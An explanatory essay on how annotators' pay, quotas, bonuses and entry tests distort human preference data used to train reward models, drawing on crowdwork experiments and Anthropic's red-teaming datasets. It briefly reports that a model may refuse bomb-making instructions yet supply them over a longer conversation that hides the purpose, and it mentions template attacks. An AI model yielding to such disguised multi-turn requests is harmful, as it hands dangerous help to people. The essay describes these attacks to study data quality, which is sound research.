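# How quotas, per-task pay and qualification tests distort human feedback data

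## Background: how human feedback is collected and what its work rules are

Human feedback data records what people think of a language model's answers. AI developers collect it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers usually use the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, who may be crowdworkers on an open platform or contractors of a data vendor, compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model further, using the reward model to score its answers, so that it produces high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

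Annotators are paid and work under rules that can affect the data they produce. Someone who earns a fixed sum per comparison and must complete fifty to get a bonus has a reason to choose quickly. If quick choices differ systematically from careful ones, the reward model will learn that pattern too.

### From the annotator's screen to the training loss

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is still the fullest public account of how one set of human feedback was collected. It describes a chat window in which a worker asks a model for help with any text-based task. The window then shows two responses. The worker picks the more helpful and honest one and marks how strong the preference is, and the conversation continues from the chosen response. A typical conversation gives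 about four comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one the worker chose.

In red-teaming conversations, workers use nearly the same interface but try to make the model misbehave, for instance by getting it to help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language. At each turn, they pick the *more harmful* response. To train a model to be harmless, the developer treats the response the worker rejected as the better one. The first batch of Anthropic's data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

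A good deal of information is lost before training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the preference scale had eight points and no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons that workers had marked with the weakest preference. They treated the rest as either-or choices with equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was or how long the worker took to decide.

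The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*, for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength *p*, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Lambert shows what happens when each strength is written as the exponential of a score, *p* = e^*r*. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of A's score leaves

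P(A preferred to B) = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent.

Training consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

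loss = −log σ( *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) ).

When the model already scores response A two points above response B, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A, and the scores barely change. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 2.13, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. The formula does not include the annotator's reason for choosing B. Any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses across many pairs, whether accuracy or mere length, can help lower the loss, which is how the habits of hurried annotators affect the learned scores.

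### Four kinds of work rule

The rules that matter most for the data are of four kinds.

- The unit of pay is the thing an annotator earns money for, usually a finished task (a piece rate) or an hour. Bai and colleagues recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn per task, and on Upwork, where paying by the hour was easy.
- A volume threshold, or quota, is a number of tasks that an annotator must complete before a payment, bonus or privilege arrives. An invented example is a bonus that starts with the hundredth comparison of the week.
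- An in-task minimum is a least amount of something inside a single task, such as words or conversation turns. *RLHS* (2025), a study of feedback on chatbots, asked participants to explain themselves and removed the data of anyone who did not write a reasonable two-sentence explanation.
- A qualification gate is a test or a record that decides who gets in or stays in. The same study admitted only workers on the research platform Prolific who had an approval rate of at least 95 percent over 100 or more earlier submissions.

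In practice the rules overlap. Prolific's entry requirement includes a quota, since a newcomer must first finish a hundred submissions for somebody else. Per-task pay also ties earnings to speed. When workers told Bai and colleagues that one version of the model took longer to answer, the researchers raised the pay, because a slower model meant fewer comparisons in an hour. They found it easier to get very good conversations from people on hourly pay, while the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80 percent of the data. This comparison is an impression from running the project, not the result of an experiment, and the two platforms also attract different people.

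Survey researchers use the word "quota" differently, to mean a target for how many people of each age group, sex or region a sample should contain. These demographic quotas determine whose opinions enter the data, while a volume threshold sets how much each person has to produce. A project can have either without the other.

### Artifacts, mistakes and honest disagreement

Two annotators who see the same pair of answers may choose differently because one made a mistake or because they have different preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Neither user is wrong, and a developer who treats their disagreement as noise loses information about how people's preferences differ.

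An artifact is a regular pattern in the data caused by how the data was collected rather than by what it is meant to measure. One well-measured example involves ordinary text labeling, not preference data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a conference course, reports an experiment with five designs of the same labeling task. Depending on the design, 27 to 34 percent of labels marked hate speech and 52 to 59 percent marked offensive language.

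Buying more labels helps with random error but not with an artifact. Suppose 60 percent of careful annotators would prefer response A to a longer response B. If a fifth of all labels are coin flips, A's expected share drops to 58 percent, so A still wins, and more labels make its lead clearer. If a fifth of the labels instead go to the longer response regardless of its content, A's expected share drops to 48 percent, so B wins, and more labels only make that wrong result look more certain.

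*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and the circumstances of the moment, such as tiredness or distraction. The model has no separate term for work rules. They would most naturally count as circumstances, but a quota applies to all annotators at once, whereas tiredness affects them at different times.

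Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how annotator errors affect preference labels. Errors that are independent and centered on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate. A persistent bias in one direction does not, even when the annotators have no contact with one another. If their errors are also correlated, a large dataset contains fewer independent observations than labels. The paper is about stress among annotators and presents a hypothesis without new data, but the algebra is the same whatever causes the bias.

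Agreement figures cannot sort these cases out. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of some 320 comparisons, where coin flipping would give 50. The other 37 percent could be slips, artifacts or real differences of opinion about what is helpful, in any mixture. (Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was a poor one.)

An annotator may also have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in PRISM, a public dataset of rated chatbot conversations, for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as answers with no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences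 made up on the spot, and only four as measurement artifacts, a term they use narrowly for signs that the annotator misread or misunderstood the task. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, they are weak evidence of how common this is, but they do show that people will give a rating even when they have no preference.

### Satisficing

In 1956, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this kind of behavior "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices searches until an option is good enough and then stops, instead of looking for the best one. Simon did not mean the term as a criticism, since a person with limited time and information often has no better method.

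Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, applied the idea of satisficing to questionnaires in 1991. Answering a question carefully means understanding it, searching one's memory, forming a judgment and matching that judgment to the available options. A satisficing respondent does some of these steps carelessly or skips them. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) lists some of the forms he discussed: choosing "I don't know", answering at random, picking the same point on the scale every time, and abandoning the survey.

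A comparison task usually has no "I don't know" button, so the shortcuts are different. An annotator can read the first response, find it acceptable and choose it without studying the second. They can also choose the longer response on the assumption that more text is more helpful, or mark the two as nearly equal.

Some of these habits do more damage than others. If the software shuffles the order of responses, picking the first one becomes random error, because a reward model that scores each response separately has no access to its position on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend randomized order as the test for satisficing. Shuffling doesn't correct the preference for length, because a response's length remains in the training data. The effect of a lazy near-tie depends on how the developer processes the comparisons. Bai and colleagues' procedure dropped the weakest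 preferences, so a lazy near-tie removed one data point without biasing the rest. If a developer keeps every comparison and forces each one to favor a response, the same click becomes nearly random or favors whichever side is easier to reach.

How far the survey findings apply to paid annotation is partly a matter of judgment. Eckman and colleagues think annotation may be more vulnerable because it is more repetitive. Their reasoning is plausible, and piece rates strengthen it, because an annotator paid per task earns more by hurrying, whereas a survey respondent only saves a few minutes.

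### Who collects the data in 2026, and what they publish

Developers mostly buy human feedback from vendors. Established vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, and newer ones include Mercor and Turing. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the task, and the buyer can expect to throw out much of the early data.

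Professionals now do some of the feedback work that general crowdworkers used to do, and some of the work has changed from choosing between two answers to writing out what a good answer must contain. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature. One of the workers it describes, a writer given the pseudonym Katya, had to install monitoring software before she could start. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and her project stopped after two days and never resumed. On her next project, she spent a Sunday night grading chatbot conversations against a list of criteria until she could no longer stay awake.

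Advertised pay is easy to find and varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed advertised rates in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at a competitor, Volga Partners. But advertisements leave out how many hours of work there will be, which hours are paid, and what an annotator must finish to keep the job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers from the labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

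Developers publish very little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. One item covers how the people behind a company's main sources of human-made data are paid, where they live and what protections they have. It is one of 34 items on the resources that go into a model, including data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had made several items stricter in between. The definition of the item on pay does not mention quotas or entry tests, so a company could answer it fully without disclosing either.

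According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it; NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Labs normally keep their instructions to annotators private too. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but the document later disappeared from public view. Lambert links to a recovered copy in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

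Researchers can usually get only the prompt, the two responses and the label, often with a timestamp. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that annotator IDs are not reliably available and workload, breaks and time on task are usually missing. An outsider who suspects that a quota shaped a dataset therefore has to look for evidence in the text and the labels.

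## Choosing the unit of pay and the volume threshold

Suppose a developer pays $8.50 for every finished set of five red-teaming conversations and nothing for an unfinished one. An annotator who spends six minutes on each conversation finishes a set in half an hour and earns $17 an hour. If she spends three minutes on each, she earns $34 an hour. Anthropic paid some of its red-teamers by the set on similar terms.

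Her incentive to continue grows as she completes more of the set. At the start, she must work half an hour to earn $8.50. After four conversations, she needs only six more minutes to earn the full $8.50, a rate of $85 an hour for those six minutes. If she stops before finishing the set, she earns nothing.

| Conversations already done | Minutes left, at six each | Hourly rate for the rest of the set |
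|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $17.00 |
| 1 | 24 | $21.25 |
| 2 | 18 | $28.33 |
| 3 | 12 | $42.50 |
| 4 | 6 | $85.00 |

Paying by the set rewards speed no more than any other pay by output. At $1.70 for each separate conversation, the annotator would still earn $17 an hour with six-minute conversations and $34 with three-minute ones. But the set also gives her a reason to keep going when she would rather stop. Suppose that after three conversations she is tired enough to want $25 an hour for continuing. If the developer pays by the conversation, she stops. If it pays by the set, she does two more, because the remaining twelve minutes are worth $42.50 an hour, and she has every reason to rush them.

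The developer can discourage rushing by rejecting bad work. If it accepts every careful set and rejects a share *r* of the rushed ones, rushing earns 34 × (1 − *r*) dollars an hour. A reviewer would have to reject half of the rushed sets to bring that down to $17, the rate for careful work. A milder shortcut needs fewer rejections but is harder to spot. A worker who spends five minutes on a conversation instead of six earns $20.40 an hour. Rejecting one such set in six would cancel the gain, but reviewers may not be able to tell a five-minute conversation from a six-minute one.

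Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, put this kind of decision into a formula. A worker chooses the quality *q* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

*p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*).

Here *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is the time and effort that work of quality *q* takes her. The two probabilities are her own guesses at her chances of getting each payment. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which gives her another reason to avoid one. But the threat of rejection motivates her to do better work only if she thinks quality affects acceptance. A careless choice between two chatbot answers usually looks the same as a careful one, so an annotator may reasonably guess that her chance of base pay hardly depends on *q*. Then only her conscience and *c*(*q*) influence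 how carefully she works, and *c*(*q*) favors less effort.

### Kinks and notches

Tax economists distinguish between two kinds of pay threshold, kinks and notches. At a kink, the rate for further work changes. For example, a developer might pay $1.50 for each of the first 50 comparisons in a day and $1 for each one after that. At a notch, total pay jumps. For example, the developer might pay $1 for every comparison and add $10 when the annotator completes her hundredth. The set of five conversations is an extreme notch because the annotator receives the entire payment at once.

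Kinks and notches lead to different predictions about where people stop. These predictions assume that each comparison takes an annotator slightly more effort than the last, because she is getting tired, and that she stops when going on is no longer worth it. If the rate drops from $1.50 to $1 after the fiftieth comparison, everyone who would do another for $1.50 but not for $1 stops at exactly 50, so stopping points cluster there. If the rate rises after the fiftieth, few people should stop near 50, because those who get close have a reason to continue at the higher rate and those unwilling to do that much more work have already quit. With a notch, few people stop just below the threshold and many stop exactly on it.

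The width of that gap follows from a short calculation. Take an annotator who has finished *k* of the *N* tasks needed for a bonus *B*. She gets *w* for each task, but each now costs her *c* in time and effort, which is more than *w*, so without the bonus she would stop. Going on loses her *c* − *w* on each remaining task and gains her *B* at the end. She finishes if

*B* > (*N* − *k*) × (*c* − *w*).

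Suppose a tired worker earns $1 per task, values the effort of each task at $1.50, and gets a $10 bonus at 100 tasks. She will finish if fewer than 20 tasks remain, so she continues if she tires at 85 but stops if she tires at 70. Doubling the bonus would keep her working in both cases. Real task counts fit this pattern less neatly because people misjudge their own speed and sometimes have to leave at a set time, so estimating bunching from a delivered dataset takes some statistical care.

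Workers also set targets of their own. According to Ho and colleagues, John Horton and Lydia Chilton estimated the lowest wages that Mechanical Turk workers would accept in 2010 and found that many workers aimed for particular earnings, such as multiples of five cents. A worker who gets 25 cents per comparison and wants to make $5 stops at 20. If many annotators at that rate of pay stop at 20 comparisons, the cause could be a preference for round sums rather than a quota.

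### Paying for the part that can be counted

A piece rate also affects how people divide their attention within each task. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled jobs in which the employer can measure only some parts of the work. When the parts compete for the same time and effort, stronger rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. If the rest matters enough, the employer may do best to weaken those rewards or even pay a fixed wage.

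The developer can count comparisons but can't see whether the annotator read the second answer to the end. At $1.70 a conversation and six minutes each, an extra minute of thought costs the annotator about 28 cents in forgone pay. Doubling the piece rate raises that to 57 cents. As long as another task is always waiting, a raise meant to reward good annotators therefore increases the pay they give up by being careful. An annotator on an hourly wage loses no pay by thinking for another minute.

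The theory assumes that people would do a reasonable job if left alone, which is fair for many annotators but not all. It also doesn't predict how large the diversion is, and a small one might not matter.

### Experiments with milestones and quotas

The experiments on volume thresholds come from ordinary crowdwork, and most of them measured quantity better than quality. In *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014) wanted to keep workers from leaving before a batch was complete. They offered three jobs on Mechanical Turk: matching different names for the same product, sorting butterfly photographs into six kinds, and finding a company's customer service number on the web. The first two had 50 tasks per worker and the third had 20. Each batch had 50 workers, who worked separately and could quit at any point.

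Within each job, the schemes divided the same bonus budget differently. A 50-cent budget spread evenly over 50 tasks adds one cent to each. Under a milestone scheme, the employer pays the bonus in lumps, for instance ten cents after every tenth task. The researchers also tried bonuses that fell or rose as the job went on. A bar at the top of the screen showed workers what they had earned and, in the milestone version, how far away the next bonus was.

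Paying at milestones kept the most workers to the end in all three jobs. Equal pay for every task, the platform's normal arrangement, did poorly in all three. Rising pay did badly in the product and butterfly jobs, probably because workers felt underpaid and left before the rate improved. Starting with high pay worked fairly well in the butterfly job, where beginners had to keep checking Wikipedia until they learned the species.

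Difallah and colleagues don't discuss whether workers tended to quit just after collecting a milestone bonus, as the notch argument implies they would. They report accuracy only for the butterfly job under the rising scheme, so their figures don't show how milestones affected the answers. In that condition, people who did many tasks were about as accurate on average as people who did few. Nobody who stayed for most of the batch scored very low, perhaps because people who were doing badly gave up early. If so, a retention bonus has the drawback of persuading some of the bad workers to stay.

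A second experiment, on correcting English essays, compared milestone bonuses with simpler pay. Workers earned 20 cents per essay. In one version they could also earn bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 cents after the third, sixth and tenth essays, so the tenth essay was worth a dollar. Over five runs, the milestone batches finished 33 percent faster on average than batches without a bonus. A third version, which raised the rate to 34 cents an essay, finished faster still but cost more. Workers in the milestone version earned only $2.44 of the $4.20 bonus budget on average, since not everyone reached every milestone.

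Workers averaged 268 seconds an essay in the milestone version and 310 in the version without a bonus. They may have hurried, or they may have got faster with practice, since workers did more essays each in the milestone version and had sped up as they learned in the earlier jobs. Scores for the corrected essays would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Difallah and colleagues reported only time, cost and the amount of work.

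In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein (2016) tested a purer quota and did check quality. For 20 days, 300 people in Japan used a phone app that asked for a short report whenever they were somewhere with poor reception. A report took two or three minutes, and the invitation expired after five minutes. One group earned 50 yen per report. Another earned 500 yen after every ten reports and nothing for an incomplete set at the end. Other groups worked toward phone-bill discounts or catalog gifts.

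Among people earning cash, those paid per report completed 49 percent of the requests and those on the quota completed 57 percent. Across the cash and discount groups, paying for every ten reports instead of each one multiplied the odds of a response by 1.36. Ikeda and Bernstein checked accuracy by comparing the locations people typed with GPS records from their phones. Accuracy was 89.2 percent with per-report pay and 88.6 percent with the quota. Response times were also similar, and neither difference was statistically significant.

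This is good evidence that a quota can raise output, but much weaker evidence that it does no harm. The accuracy check covered about 20 people per group, and the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about seven percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published spread. About one in seven of the quota group's reports would not have been produced under per-report pay. If those extra reports had been 30 points less accurate than the rest, average accuracy would have fallen by only about four points, which a check of that size could easily miss.

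The phone app also left people little room to rush, because requests arrived at most five times a day, in places where reception happened to be bad. But an annotator with an endless queue of comparisons can rush through a set to get paid.

People disliked the quota even though it made them more productive. After the study, 62 percent of those who answered a questionnaire ranked per-task pay first, and some complained about losing the "unused fraction" of a set. Ikeda and Bernstein suggest paying part of the money for incomplete sets. In the red-teaming example, if the developer paid $1 for each conversation and $3.50 for completing the set, a full set would still cost $8.50, but the last conversation would pay $4.50 instead of $8.50. Fewer people would force themselves to finish, and those who stopped early would still be paid for the conversations they had completed.

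Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, whose work Ho and colleagues summarize, found that raising pay on Mechanical Turk made people do more tasks but not do them better. They also found that a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. That quota paid for each completed word puzzle instead of each word found, so workers had to find more correct answers to reach it, whereas annotators can meet a quota of 50 comparisons with any 50 clicks.

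No published experiment appears to have assigned people different quotas while they compared chatbot answers. The effect of quotas on quantity probably carries over to this work, since it depends on people wanting the money and hating to lose it. The reassuring findings on quality are less likely to carry over, because they come from tasks with checkable answers or from a setting where people couldn't hurry.

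### Bonuses for good work

A developer can also tie the threshold to quality. Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75 percent of the errors that other workers found. Those offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus.

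The effect of that unconditional dollar seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues think that people worked harder because they were unsure how much they had to do to avoid rejection, and had more to lose when the pay was higher. They tested this by telling some workers that finding a single error would guarantee their base pay. Workers with that guarantee and no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Another difference that matters for annotation is that each person did the proofreading job only once. With no second article to hurry on to, workers didn't give up more pay by being careful when the pay was higher, as they would with a higher piece rate.

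The wording of the threshold had a surprisingly large effect. Ho and colleagues told some workers to find at least 25 percent of the errors that other workers found, and told another group to find at least five. The article contained 20 errors, so the two targets were nearly the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors. They didn't know the total, so they may have thought they needed more than five. If so, a clear and easy minimum can lower effort by showing people how little is enough. However, workers with the five-error target didn't stop reading earlier, so they weren't simply leaving once they had found five.

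A target of 100 percent gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people thought they couldn't reach it. A five-cent bonus had no noticeable effect, but above that, each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found. Sensible bonuses helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, but didn't significantly improve transcriptions of handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who spent longer did better on the tasks where bonuses worked. Extra time made little difference to the transcriptions, since replaying a recording may not make an unclear word easier to understand.

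Ho and colleagues call the first kind of job effort-responsive and suggest testing for it with a simple pilot that pays a few workers a flat fee and checks whether those who take longer do better work. Comparing chatbot answers is probably effort-responsive in some cases and not in others. Workers who put more effort into checking whether a piece of code runs do it better, but those choosing the warmer of two condolence messages may not improve much on their first careful reading. A developer would also need a way to score workers' choices before running the pilot, and many preference pairs have no such measure.

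Thresholds can look cheap because most workers miss the bonus. Shin, Ok and colleagues (2018), in *On the Posted Pricing in Crowdsourcing*, offered 480 Mechanical Turk workers a similar proofreading job under eight pay schemes, and 172 took it. One scheme paid ten cents plus $1.40 for finding 90 percent of the errors, and attracted 26 workers. Another paid a flat $1.60 and attracted 27. The threshold group did better work and cost $6.80 in total, against $43.20 for the flat-rate group. Base pay for the threshold group comes to $2.60, which leaves $4.20 for exactly three bonuses, so the other 23 workers earned ten cents each.

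Threshold bonuses also did better than bonuses proportional to the number of errors found. With a threshold of 90 percent, a bonus of 40 cents produced about as much useful work as a proportional bonus of up to $1.40, which cost 5.7 times as much. Shin and colleagues suggest that workers under a threshold prefer to finish because stopping halfway may earn them nothing. That would be an effect of the notch in pay, but they didn't test it. Each scheme had only about 20 people, and because everyone saw the pay before deciding to take part, the schemes may have attracted different people.

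How much a bonus helps depends on base pay. UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes a proofreading experiment by Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq with 500 Mechanical Turk workers. When base pay was low, raising the bonus from ten cents to a dollar increased the share of people who earned it from 21 to 36 percent. When base pay was a dollar, the share rose only from 34 to 37 percent. Many participants found no errors, which supports the suspicion that some people submit nothing useful and hope to be paid anyway.

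Of these experiments, the one in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) is the closest to AI data work. It tested the effects of both bonuses and clearer instructions. 307 people judged whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. One group received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without help. A second group received detailed rules about steps, ramps and handrails, and a third received an incomplete version of those rules. Half of the participants could also earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

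The rules raised accuracy from 74.9 to 85.6 percent, and the bonus raised it from 78.2 to 80.1 percent. People with the bonus took 27 percent longer per picture. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only to people who had the full rules, which makes sense, because trying harder doesn't help much if nobody has explained what counts as correct. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because one of the researchers had used those same rules to decide the correct answers. People without the full rules had to guess criteria that the others could read on the screen.

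An annotator told to pick "the more helpful response" is in much the same position as the people with the general standard, so for preference data, a developer may get more from clearer instructions than from a bonus. But when developers write instructions, they decide what annotators are supposed to prefer, and a developer who wants to learn what people actually like can't write all of that down in advance.

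Where there is no answer key, an employer can pay people for predicting one another's answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* describes another Mechanical Turk experiment, in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. That makes sense for factual questions that most workers get right, but it would be risky for preference pairs. An annotator who expects others to choose the longer answer would earn more by choosing it too, and someone with an unusual but sincere preference would lose money by reporting it. The resulting labels would agree with one another, but they would record what annotators think is popular rather than what they prefer.

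Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, object to this whole approach. They argue that heavy reliance on financial rewards wears down people's interest in the work, so platforms then have to add more rewards and tighter controls. Their evidence includes a 1973 experiment in which children who already liked drawing drew less in their free time after receiving a promised reward. They also cite Wikipedia, where people write good articles without pay.

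The objection has some force for red-teaming, which can be an enjoyable puzzle, but less for repetitive work such as comparing hundreds of pairs of travel itineraries. Laux and colleagues make the same point about their own task, which used pictures of doorways and held little interest to begin with. Difallah and colleagues also cite a comparison in which volunteers and paid workers did work of similar quality, but the paid workers were faster. Few people would rank chatbot answers all day for pleasure, so the practical choice for most developers is how to pay.

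### Hourly pay or pay per task

The classic evidence for piece rates is Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company. Ho and colleagues recount that workers' performance improved significantly when the company switched from hourly wages to pay per installed unit. Auto glass is a favorable case for piece rates because customers complain when a badly fitted windshield leaks, and careless preference labels draw no such complaints.

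Vendors have argued the opposite for AI data. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for the company's customers, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It objects mainly that per-task pay leads annotators to hurry through the instructions and do as little as they can without getting into trouble. They also skip difficult tasks, so the dataset contains too few hard cases. And since developers keep changing their instructions, a price that was fair one week can be too low the next.

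If a developer offers equal numbers of five-minute and fifteen-minute comparisons at the same price and lets annotators skip tasks, they can earn three times as much per hour by choosing the short ones. Even if every label is careful, the reward model will train on few long answers and learn little about what makes a long answer good. Checking labels one at a time would never reveal the problem. A developer can fix it by assigning tasks or by pricing them according to difficulty, although Mercor warns that annotators will dispute the prices.

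Mercor has a financial interest in this advice. It charges customers a percentage of annotators' earnings, so more hours and higher hourly rates both increase its income. The guide acknowledges that vendors on such terms may recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires. It gives reasons why hourly pay would produce better data and says that many leading labs have adopted it, but it provides no measurements. Bai and colleagues' favorable impression of their hourly workers doesn't establish that hourly pay produces better data either.

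Hourly pay also creates distortions, most obviously because it gives people no financial reason to work quickly. Mercor suggests hiring people who care about the work and watching for anyone who is unusually slow, which is easy to do with timers and activity trackers. But if annotators learn that the slowest among them lose their places, an hourly wage begins to feel like a piece rate with an unannounced quota.

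The mixed schemes in Mercor's guide reintroduce thresholds. One is a maximum paid time for each task. If the limit is 20 minutes, pay per minute drops to zero at that point, which is a kink, so annotators have a reason to finish by then or to avoid tasks that look likely to run over. Another is a bonus for working a target number of hours in a week, which is a notch. Someone who is an hour short on Sunday evening has the same reason to keep going as the annotator with four conversations done, but she gains nothing by rushing because the bonus depends on hours worked. A bonus per task on top of the hourly wage gives annotators a mild reason to work quickly, and Mercor advises combining it with a quality requirement.

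Surprise raises may also work in one marketplace but not another. An experiment on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, found that workers did better when the employer promised $3 an hour and then raised it to $4 than when it paid either rate from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect on Mechanical Turk, where their task took about nine minutes.

None of the experiments described here compared preference labels from similar annotators on hourly and per-task pay, so a developer has to choose without that evidence. Much depends on what kind of errors haste produces. Suppose a piece rate yields twice as many labels as hourly pay for the same budget, but the hurried annotators sometimes choose at random. If a share *s* of their labels are coin flips, each label carries about (1 − *s*)² as much information as a careful one, at least for pairs where opinion is fairly evenly divided.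 Under these assumptions, the piece rate yields more information in total as long as 2 × (1 − *s*)² is greater than 1, which holds until about 29 percent of the labels are random.

The calculation changes if hurried annotators share a bias, such as favoring longer answers or ones with tidy headings, because collecting more labels doesn't correct it. Wasted hours under hourly pay cost money, but they don't bias labels toward one kind of answer. Hourly pay is therefore the safer default for comparisons where annotators can easily fall back on length or formatting. A developer who prefers a piece rate would do well to pay some annotators by the hour to label the same pairs and check whether their choices differ.

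## Setting minimum numbers of conversations and turns

A developer also has to decide how much work makes up a task, whether it pays by the hour or by the task. For chatbot conversations, it chooses how many conversations an annotator must hold and how many turns each conversation must last. A turn here is one message from the annotator and the model's reply.

Developers have reasons to want more than one turn. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. They report that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but supply them over a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Even so, 19 of the 22 interviewees worked on single-turn attacks.

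Longer conversations also give more data for the money. If an annotator chooses between two replies at every turn, five one-turn conversations yield five preference pairs, and five four-turn conversations yield 20. At $8.50 per set of five conversations, each pair costs $1.70 in the first case and about 43 cents in the second.

An annotator paid by the set has an incentive to finish quickly. With no minimum, she can send one message, pick a reply and move on, which gives the developer little data. With a minimum of four turns, she may find out on the first turn whether her attack works and then have three more to fill. If the developer weights all pairs equally, as Anthropic did, those three filler turns together count three times as much as the attack. If she stops as soon as the rule allows, her conversations will cluster at the minimum length.

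### Anthropic's sets of five

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Of these workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

The researchers gave workers a short list of example topics but otherwise let them choose how to attack. Before each conversation, workers briefly described their planned attack, and afterward they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

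Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns per conversation but didn't enforce this. Most conversations had one to four turns, and some had more, so workers seem to have treated four as a maximum more than a minimum. A worker could apparently stop after one turn and still have the conversation count toward her set.

Workers could also do as many sets as they liked, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Those 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, or 125 sets. At $8.50 a set, a Mechanical Turk worker would have earned around $1,060 for that many. The remaining workers averaged fewer than 30 attacks each.

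Some workers relied on template attacks. Ganguli and colleagues give the example "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With 40 groups of people for X and 26 letters for Y, a worker has 1,040 attacks, enough for 208 sets, without needing another idea. The researchers attribute this to the incentive to work quickly on Mechanical Turk. In the datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset, they note that many of these attacks are redundant but don't say how many.

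### Other reasons for using a template

The researchers inferred the role of pay from how Mechanical Turk works and didn't test it. At least two other explanations deserve a look.

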